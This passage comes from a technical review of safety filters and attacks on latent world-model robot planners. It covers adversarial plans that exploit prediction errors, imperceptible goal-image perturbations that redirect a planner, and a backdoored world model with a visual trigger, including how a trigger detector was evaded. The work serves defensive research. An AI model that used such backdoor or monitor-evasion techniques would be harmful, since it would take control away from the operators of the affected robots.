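The safety value is needed because a spill can become unavoidable before it is visible. Suppose someone has just yanked up the closed end of the bag. The sweets are still inside, so $\ell(z) = 0.8$, but even the best action leads to a value of −0.5. Then $V(z) = \min(0.8, -0.5) = -0.5$. In one simulated run, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

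This value resembles LeCun's critic, but it depends on the worst moment instead of the sum of costs, so later good outcomes cannot offset a spill.

The filter reduced topplings in the simulated task from 36% to 20% of trials and raised success from 64% to 80%. On the real arm, a policy trained on demonstrations with a sealed bag spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled in four of 15, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. A more careful policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter, which suggests that the filter did not interfere with it. The improvement on the real arm is large, though the samples are small.

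Each new limit requires new labels and a new safety value. *AnySafe* (2025) makes the limit adjustable while the robot is running by defining forbidden states as those whose embeddings are similar enough to a chosen embedding. This is a goal-image energy in reverse, because the robot avoids the chosen embedding instead of seeking it. Here too, the similarity may reflect the light or the arm's pose more than the danger.

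### Unfamiliar states

The filter for the Skittles bag was trained only on red bags on a wooden table. It still prevented spills with green and purple bags and with a black cloth over the table. M&M's bags are stiffer, and the filter failed to prevent spills with two of the three kinds. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to Skittles bags, while the predictor still predicted that they would move like Skittles bags.

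Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. In a simulation with a small car, the researchers removed right turns from the training data, and the filter then treated a state as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

A world model is dangerous when it predicts an escape that doesn't exist. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model of a car that must avoid two forbidden regions, one of which the car never entered in the training data. When the model predicted the car driving into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place outside it, so a filter would classify the plan as safe. A world model could make the same error with the cup's handle.

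Their remedy is to train several predictors and measure their disagreement $u$. The safety measure becomes

$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant and $\epsilon$ a threshold. With $\kappa = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.3$ and a disagreement of 0.5, the result is at most −0.2, so the filter treats the state as a failure even if the classifier calls it safe. Seo and colleagues report that this prevented failures in three camera-based tasks, including one in which a person played Jenga through a robot arm.

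Conformal calibration uses held-out examples to choose the threshold $\epsilon$ with a known error rate. These examples are all familiar, because nobody has examples of the unknown. The guarantee therefore limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar movement for an unfamiliar one, but not how often an unfamiliar danger gets through. Predictors trained on the same recordings can also agree on the same mistake.

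### When the embedding omits the obstacle

A safety filter can use only the information that its encoder keeps. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a JEPA planner that uses CEM and a goal image to push a ball through a simulated maze. In each trial they placed one block at random, visible only to the camera. When the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes. They labelled an action a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

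One experiment compared three filters. The first used the planner's own embedding, the second used an embedding from a world model also trained on the hazard labels, and the third used a small separate encoder trained only on the labels. Each filter's threshold was the 11th-lowest score among 598 held-out hazards, so a new hazard of the same kind has at most a 2% chance of getting through.

| Filter's embedding | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions rejected | Goals reached | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
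|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | – | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's own | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Planner's, trained with labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

All three filters met the 2% target across all hazards, within sampling error. But the filter on the planner's embedding let through 15% of the hazards that involved the block. The researchers confirmed the cause of these misses with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, making the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. This filter gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, accepting the hazardous action in 116 pairs and rejecting the safe one in 484.

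The separate encoder did much better. It needed only the same images and labels, and no change to the planner. It allowed more wall contacts than the other filters, but far fewer than with no filter. In the planner trials, it used a slightly stricter classifier, which rejected 19% of safe actions.

Mootz and colleagues also propose a measure that an auditor can compute from labelled recordings. They group similar embeddings and actions into cells and count the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. If a cell holds nine safe actions and one hazard, a filter that must accept or reject each cell as a whole has to reject all ten to stop the hazard. The share was 96–97% for the planner's embedding and 44–46% for the separate encoder.

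The calibration used random actions, whereas a planner searches for actions with a low cost. The 2% bound therefore doesn't cover the actions the planner proposes, and the researchers leave this case for future work.

*JEPA-Shield* (2026) converts predicted embeddings into physical movements, estimates the shape of the unsafe region from the encoder's features, and checks the movements against that region. An auditor could understand this check more easily than a score on an embedding. The method's safety guarantee is probabilistic, depends on several assumptions, and covers only the end of each block of actions. It would also miss any obstacle that the encoder's features leave out.

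Control barrier functions are a more gradual kind of limit. A barrier function $h$ is positive in safe states, and the controller allows only actions that keep $h$ from falling too quickly. If $h$ may lose at most a fifth of its value per step, it can fall from 1.0 to 0.8 and then to 0.64, so the robot slows down as it approaches the limit. Mootz and colleagues summarise work on learning barrier functions that take embeddings as input, including a proof that such a function keeps the real system safe if it leaves a margin proportional to the world model's prediction error. A second margin is necessary if safe and unsafe states share an embedding. Calculating either margin requires the true state, which a robot with only a camera does not have.

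### How far the tests reach LeCun's guardrail claim

LeCun expects an agent to be safe by construction if its predicted states are checked against fixed guardrails. Latent safety filters have much of that structure, since each is a separate function that checks the predicted result of an action, whatever the task. Nakamura and colleagues used the same filter, unchanged, with a human operator and two different policies, which supports the part of LeCun's claim that a guardrail can be independent of the task.

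The results do not support the claim that safety limits hold "by construction". With the filters in use, topplings still occurred in 20% of simulated trials, spills in four of 15 real trials and wall contacts in 6% of the maze trials. Nakamura and colleagues write that their implementation lacks formal assurances because the world model, the classifier and the safety value can all contain errors.

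LeCun's guardrails would be hard-wired, whereas the ones in these experiments were trained on labelled examples. A fixed limit on a force sensor's reading would at least avoid the classifier's errors. None of these experiments tests such a limit in a JEPA planner, or tests guardrails at several levels of a hierarchy or alongside a configurator that changes the weights.

Each filter also guarded against only the few kinds of failure that its designers had chosen and were able to record. The Skittles filter relied on 150 deliberate spills. Engineers can't deliberately crush people's hands to collect examples, so for the worst outcomes they would need simulated examples or a rule that treats everything unfamiliar as forbidden. The M&M's bags show that they would also have to revise the guardrail when the robot encountered something new.

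## Stress tests: plans and inputs that fool the cost

Byrnes predicted that a planner searching for low-cost plans would also find errors that lower the cost. Researchers have since measured how often this happens and tested the effects of an outsider altering a planner's images or world model. All of these experiments ran in simulators.

### Why a search favours prediction errors

A plan's predicted cost is its true cost plus the world model's error. Suppose the error for familiar plans lies between −3 and 3. Early in the search, one plan may have a true cost of 40 and another 20, and errors of that size can't reverse their order. Some rounds later, the remaining candidates may all have true costs of about 5, so the choice among them depends mostly on the errors. Errors also tend to be larger for plans unlike the recordings, so a bad plan can end up with the lowest predicted cost. A plan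 that scores well only because of an error in the predictor or the cost is called an adversarial plan, and a longer search is more likely to find one.

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, describe planning as an adversarial attack on the agent's own model. In one example, they controlled a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. The cost was the distance to three targets: a product rate of 130 kmol per hour, a pressure of 2,850 kPa, and a 63% share of one substance in the outflow. They trained a network on about half a million steps of simulated operation, then used it to plan 30 hours of valve settings. The plan moved the valves abruptly, the reactor behaved very differently from the prediction, and the pressure exceeded its safety limit. An auditor could have read every term of this cost in ordinary units and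 still not known that the plan would break the limit.

Boney and colleagues also tracked predicted and true reward during the search. On Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a gradient-based search kept the predicted reward high while the true reward fell. The effect was weaker with CEM. On Cartpole, which has only one action to choose at each step, the two rewards stayed close.

To fix this, they penalized unfamiliar plans. They trained a second network to remove noise from recorded stretches of states and actions. The network does this badly on stretches unlike the recordings, so its error measures unfamiliarity. With the penalty, the reactor plan reached its targets in about ten hours, much faster than the conventional controllers. On Half-cheetah, the average total reward with CEM rose from 10,955 to 12,967, although both figures varied by about 3,000 between runs. The gradient-based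 search failed completely without the penalty and reached 12,796 with it.

With the penalty, an agent learning from its own experience improved quickly for about ten episodes and then stopped improving, which Boney and colleagues attribute at least partly to a lack of exploration. Byrnes warned of this kind of trade-off when he wrote that penalties on unfamiliar plans could cripple learning.

### Counting the plans that a search loses

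Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect in planners that use a goal-image energy. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. They run the planner once on each problem and execute the current plan after every round of the search, starting from the same position each time. Among the problems that a plan from at least one round solves, the adversarial rate is the share that the final plan fails to solve.

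In the Wall environment, DINO-WM with CEM solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after the usual 30, and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. Tian and colleagues compared plans on 61 Wall problems that the planner had solved in an earlier round but failed in a later one. The failing plan had the lower predicted cost every time. They also executed 50 candidate plans from single rounds. The difference in true cost between two candidates was on average 85% of the predicted difference after 10 rounds, but only 44% after 20.

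The test may overstate the problem somewhat. DINO-WM solved 122 of the 148 Wall problems in at least one round but never more than about 83 in a single round, so some early successes were probably luck. The steady fall in success after round 11 does not depend on those early successes.

No score based on the model's own predictions reliably separated failed plans from successful ones. Tian and colleagues scored plans by predicted cost, by distance from the training data, and by several other measures of unfamiliarity. They report AUROC, the probability that a score correctly ranks a random failed plan against a random successful one, where 0.5 is chance. The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, and the best score based on predictions reached 0.63. On Wall, the predicted end states of all but one adversarial plan were as close to the training data as real images are. Decoding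 the predicted states into pictures would therefore probably show an ordinary scene.

Limiting the size of actions, as V-JEPA 2-AC's planner does, removed only some of the bad plans. Restricting actions to the range of the training data lowered the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%. On Cube, the rate stayed at 16% because the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

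### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues check each plan against the embeddings predicted for it. They train a small network on the recordings to infer the action between two consecutive embeddings. During planning, the network infers actions from the predicted embeddings, and the planner penalises any difference between these and the planned actions. The tested models predict one embedding for every five actions, and many sequences lead to the same place, so the network infers only the sum of the five actions. On a line, for example, the moves 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 both end two units to the right.

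If $\hat c(a)$ is the predicted cost of a plan and $r(a)$ its average squared mismatch, the planner minimises

$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \lambda\, r(a).$$

The planner minimizes the predicted cost plus $\lambda$ times the mismatch, and it resets $\lambda$ in every round to match the spread of the two terms among the candidates. Suppose an adversarial plan has a predicted cost of 1 and a mismatch of 4, while a working plan has a cost of 3 and a mismatch of 1. With $\lambda = 1$ the totals are 5 and 4, so the planner chooses the working plan. With $\lambda = 0.5$ they are 3 and 3.5, so it chooses the adversarial one.

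The table shows each planner's adversarial rate without the check, then the success rate of its final plan without and with the check. JEPA-WM is the model of Terver and colleagues. MPPI (model predictive path integral control) is a search method like CEM that averages its candidate plans, giving more weight to lower-cost ones. For MPPI, the adversarial rate is measured on this average plan and the success rates are measured on a sampled plan.

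| World model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
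| LeWorldModel | Push-T | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel | Two-Room | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel | Two-Room | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check raised success for all seven planners with an adversarial rate of 14% or more, and five of these gains were statistically significant. It brought no significant gain for the other six, and most of them did worse. Tian and colleagues recommend measuring the adversarial rate first and not adding the check to sound planners. Measuring the rate requires a simulator, or a robot that someone can return to the same starting position after every attempt.

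Replanning hides much of the problem. Under the standard Wall procedure, which stops each search after 10 rounds and then plans again, DINO-WM reached 88% success by its second plan without the check and 89% with it. On Cube, the check still raised success with replanning from 70% to 81%. Measuring only success with replanning would miss most of the bad plans on Wall. Replanning also cannot undo some mistakes, such as a robot knocking over a full cup.

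Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data. In the images the agent moves two units per unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The model learned both, its validation error looked normal, and the search exploited the discrepancy by choosing actions that were too large. Further training on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82% and cut the adversarial rate to 5%. The highest rates in the table therefore come partly from one faulty dataset. On Wall the check did almost as well as this correction without using any information about the fault. A penalty on disagreement between five predictors, which resembles the remedy of Seo and colleagues, did worse than the check, reaching 61%.

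The check adds at most 3.1% to planning time, but it tests only whether a plan agrees with its own prediction. In the earlier gripper example, a handle that never appeared in the recordings blocks the path to the cup. The planned action is (4, 2), and the predicted embedding moves from (1, 1) to (5, 3). The network infers (4, 2) from those embeddings, so the mismatch is zero, but the gripper still hits the handle. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) proposes a similar score for models that generate actions and an imagined future together, and notes that agreement within the imagined future does not show what will really happen. The search may also find plans that exploit the check. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of rounds on Wall, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%.

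The cost function is the same in the round that finds a working plan and in the round that loses it, so inspecting the cost alone would reveal no fault. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) reports a case in which the cost itself is sound. The cost separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when applied to the image that the simulator actually reached, but 0.54 when applied to the model's prediction of that image. Singh found a similar gap when he moved a learned cost from real to predicted embeddings.

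### Failures that are not adversarial

Many plans fail simply because the search was too small. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that on Push-T, using the same score, a single plan succeeded in 12.5% of episodes with a small search and 67.4% with the standard one. This agrees with the low adversarial rates on Push-T in the table.

*IMWM* (2026) replaced the learned predictor with the simulator, so the planner scored real outcomes. The planner barely improved, and on one task it did worse. The paper attributes the remaining failures to the limited search. But the test kept the same embedding distance as the cost, so a misleading distance could also have caused some of the failures.

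More search helps a planner that has missed a good plan, but it can harm one whose plan scores well because of a prediction error. *Search or Scoring?* distinguishes these failures by scoring a known solution, the expert's actions, with the planner's cost. The search is at fault if the expert's actions score better than the failed plan, and the scoring is at fault if they score worse. In its experiments, the type of failure depended on both the environment and the world model.

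Another approach is to retrain the predictor. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* trains the world model further on expert recordings altered to make its errors as large as possible. This smooths the cost that a gradient-based search descends. After any retraining, an auditor would have to repeat earlier tests.

### Small changes to the goal image

In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) altered only the goal image, leaving LeWorldModel's weights, search and cost formula unchanged. They changed each colour value by at most 4 on the 0–255 scale, too little for a person to notice. They chose the changes to make the encoder represent the Push-T block about 17 pixels from its true target, roughly twice the error that the task allows. The attack requires the encoder's weights, which are public in this case.

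The researchers ran the same 300 episodes with the original goal image and with the altered one. Success fell from 87.0% to 32.3%. With changes of up to 8, it fell to 21.3%, close to the 18.3% the planner reached when given an actual picture of the wrong goal. Random noise of up to 8 had no effect. The planner still worked normally, but towards a different goal. With changes of up to 8, the block ended closer to the false target than to the true one in 65% of episodes.

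The table gives success rates for all four of LeWorldModel's standard tasks.

| Task | Original goal image | Changes up to 4 | Changes up to 8 | Openly wrong goal | Random noise up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 87.0% | 32.3% | 21.3% | 18.3% | 87.7% |
| Two-Room | 86.0% | 38.4% | 30.0% | 38.4% | 87.2% |
| Reacher | 61.2% | 29.6% | 26.0% | 17.6% | 60.4% |
| Cube | 70.0% | 53.6% | 53.2% | 55.6% | 70.8% |

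Success fell less on Cube even though the encoder was just as easy to fool there. In 73% of episodes, the cube was already close enough to its goal at the start. In the rest, the planner succeeded only 38.8% of the time even with the original image. The same caveat applies to LeWorldModel's usual Cube scores, since Bhosikar and colleagues drew their episodes in the same way as the official benchmark.

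LeWorldModel has a built-in monitor called surprise, which measures the difference between the predicted next embedding and the embedding of the next image. The monitor detected every case in which the researchers altered a single camera frame. When they altered every frame consistently, it detected 44% to 59% of cases at a setting that gives false alarms on 5% of normal clips. It cannot detect an altered goal image, because the predictor makes no prediction of the goal image to compare it with. The penalty against collapse gave no protection, because it controls how embeddings are spread over many images and doesn't limit how far one embedding moves when its image changes slightly.

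Someone inspecting the cost function would have seen the correct formula and a goal picture that looked right. The change appears only in the 192 numbers the encoder computes from the picture. One possible test is to photograph the goal again and compare the two embeddings. In Push-T, the embedding of a fresh rendering of the same scene was 0.34 from the original in squared distance, while that of a scene with the block at the false target was 278 away.

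The same comparison would raise false alarms on Reacher. When Bhosikar and colleagues re-rendered its scenes, the checkerboard floor shifted slightly. This irrelevant difference moved the embedding by 223, more than the 193 caused by a real arm movement of 23 degrees. Using the new rendering as the goal image cut success from 56% to 27%, even without an attacker.

Bhosikar and colleagues also reproduced the weak correlation that Hu and colleagues found between latent distance and the state of the task in Push-T, but it rose to 0.41 among the closest 5% of scene pairs. As in Singh's Two-Room tests, latent distance soon levels off, so most pairs of scenes look about equally far apart. Near the goal, the distance depends strongly on the block, so an attacker who falsifies the block's position can redirect the planner.

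The researchers suggest three defences: smoothing the images or reducing their colour precision, comparing the goal image with the first camera image, and training the encoder on altered images. They tested none of these defences, and they warn that attackers who know about an added detector can usually get around it. They also did not test printed pictures or objects in front of a real camera, or an attacker without access to the encoder's weights.

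### A world model with a hidden trigger

*When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who tampers with a world model before releasing it and has no access afterwards. The victim downloads the model, chooses the goal image and runs the ordinary planner on clean data. The tampering adds a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain visual trigger is in the camera image. The model's predictions then make plans that begin with the attacker's chosen action look closest to the goal, so the planner selects them.

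Riaño and colleagues tested tampered versions of LeWorldModel on its four tasks. As a control, they tested the same trigger on untampered models trained further on clean data. The table gives success rates.

| Task | Tampered, no trigger | Tampered, trigger | Untampered, no trigger | Untampered, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 78.0% | 10.7% | 81% | 52% |
| Two-Room | 86.7% | 28.7% | 87% | 87% |
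| Push-T | 82.0% | 1.3% | 96% | 94% |
| Cube | 66.7% | 24.7% | 68% | 60% |

The control matters most on Reacher, where the trigger alone lowered an untampered model's success rate by 29 points. An ordinary reaction to an unfamiliar image therefore explains the smaller part of the tampered model's drop on that task. Success rates don't show whether the attacker controls the robot, so the researchers also compared the robot's actions with the attacker's chosen action, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The tampered models scored between 0.69 and 0.95, and the untampered ones scored about 0. In a test on Reacher, the effect began when the trigger appeared and ended when it disappeared. Changing the number of candidates, elites or search rounds did not prevent the effect.

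An auditor inspecting the cost function would have found nothing unusual, because the formula, the goal image and the planning code were all genuine. In tests without the trigger, the planner would have performed almost normally on most tasks. The tampering is in the encoder and predictor, which supply the embeddings that the formula compares. To see its effect on the planner's behaviour, the auditor would need images that contain the trigger, and only the attacker knows what the trigger is.

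Replacing the objective doesn't necessarily help either. Riaño and colleagues also attacked Dreamer, which trains a policy on imagined futures. The victim replaced the supplied reward predictor with one trained for its own task, then trained a new policy. In a walking task, the trigger cut the policy's score from 961 to 42. When the victim instead trained the same simulated body to run, the score still fell from 445 to 40, although the robot followed the attacker's chosen action less closely. Policies trained on untampered models kept nearly all of their score under the same trigger.

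### Attempts to remove or detect the backdoor

Riaño and colleagues tried four repairs that a victim could make without knowing the trigger, including further training on clean data and removing suspicious units from the network. The table shows results for the Reacher planner. The last column gives the share of steps with the trigger in view where the action stayed close to the attacker's choice.

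| Repair | Success, no trigger | Success, trigger | Steps near the attacker's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 10.6% | 95% |
| More training on clean data | 81% | 8% | 39% |
| Removing 10% of units with low activity, then training | 82% | 7% | 39% |
| Removing 10% of units sensitive to perturbation | 80% | 3% | 86% |
| Removing 80% of units sensitive to perturbation | 32% | 16% | 23% |
| Training to match a briefly retrained copy | 67% | 5% | 27% |

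Most repairs weakened the attacker's control over the action, but none restored the planner's performance when the trigger was in view. With Dreamer, much more aggressive retraining did remove the trigger's effect, but it lowered the policy's score without the trigger from 961 to 648. The same retraining lowered an untampered model's score to 156.

Ordinary quality checks also do not reliably detect tampering. Three of four tampered models fell within the range of seven clean models on measures such as image-reconstruction error, while the fourth stood out clearly. LeWorldModel does not reconstruct images, so this comparison appears to cover only the Dreamer models.

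Detecting the trigger during operation worked better at first. One detector mixes each camera image with several clean images and checks whether the embedding stays unusually constant. It perfectly separated images with and without the trigger for both reported kinds of trigger. When the researchers changed the backdoor to evade the detector, its AUROC fell to 0.49, no better than guessing, and the attacker still controlled 96% of the episodes with the trigger. Another method scans the model for a hidden target embedding, but it was reliable only when the tester already knew that target.

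A controller that detects a trigger still needs a safe fallback that does not depend on the suspect world model. Comparing the predicted next state with the next camera image could also reveal tampering, but only after the robot has carried out the first affected action, and the robot would then need the same kind of fallback. Riaño and colleagues did not test one.
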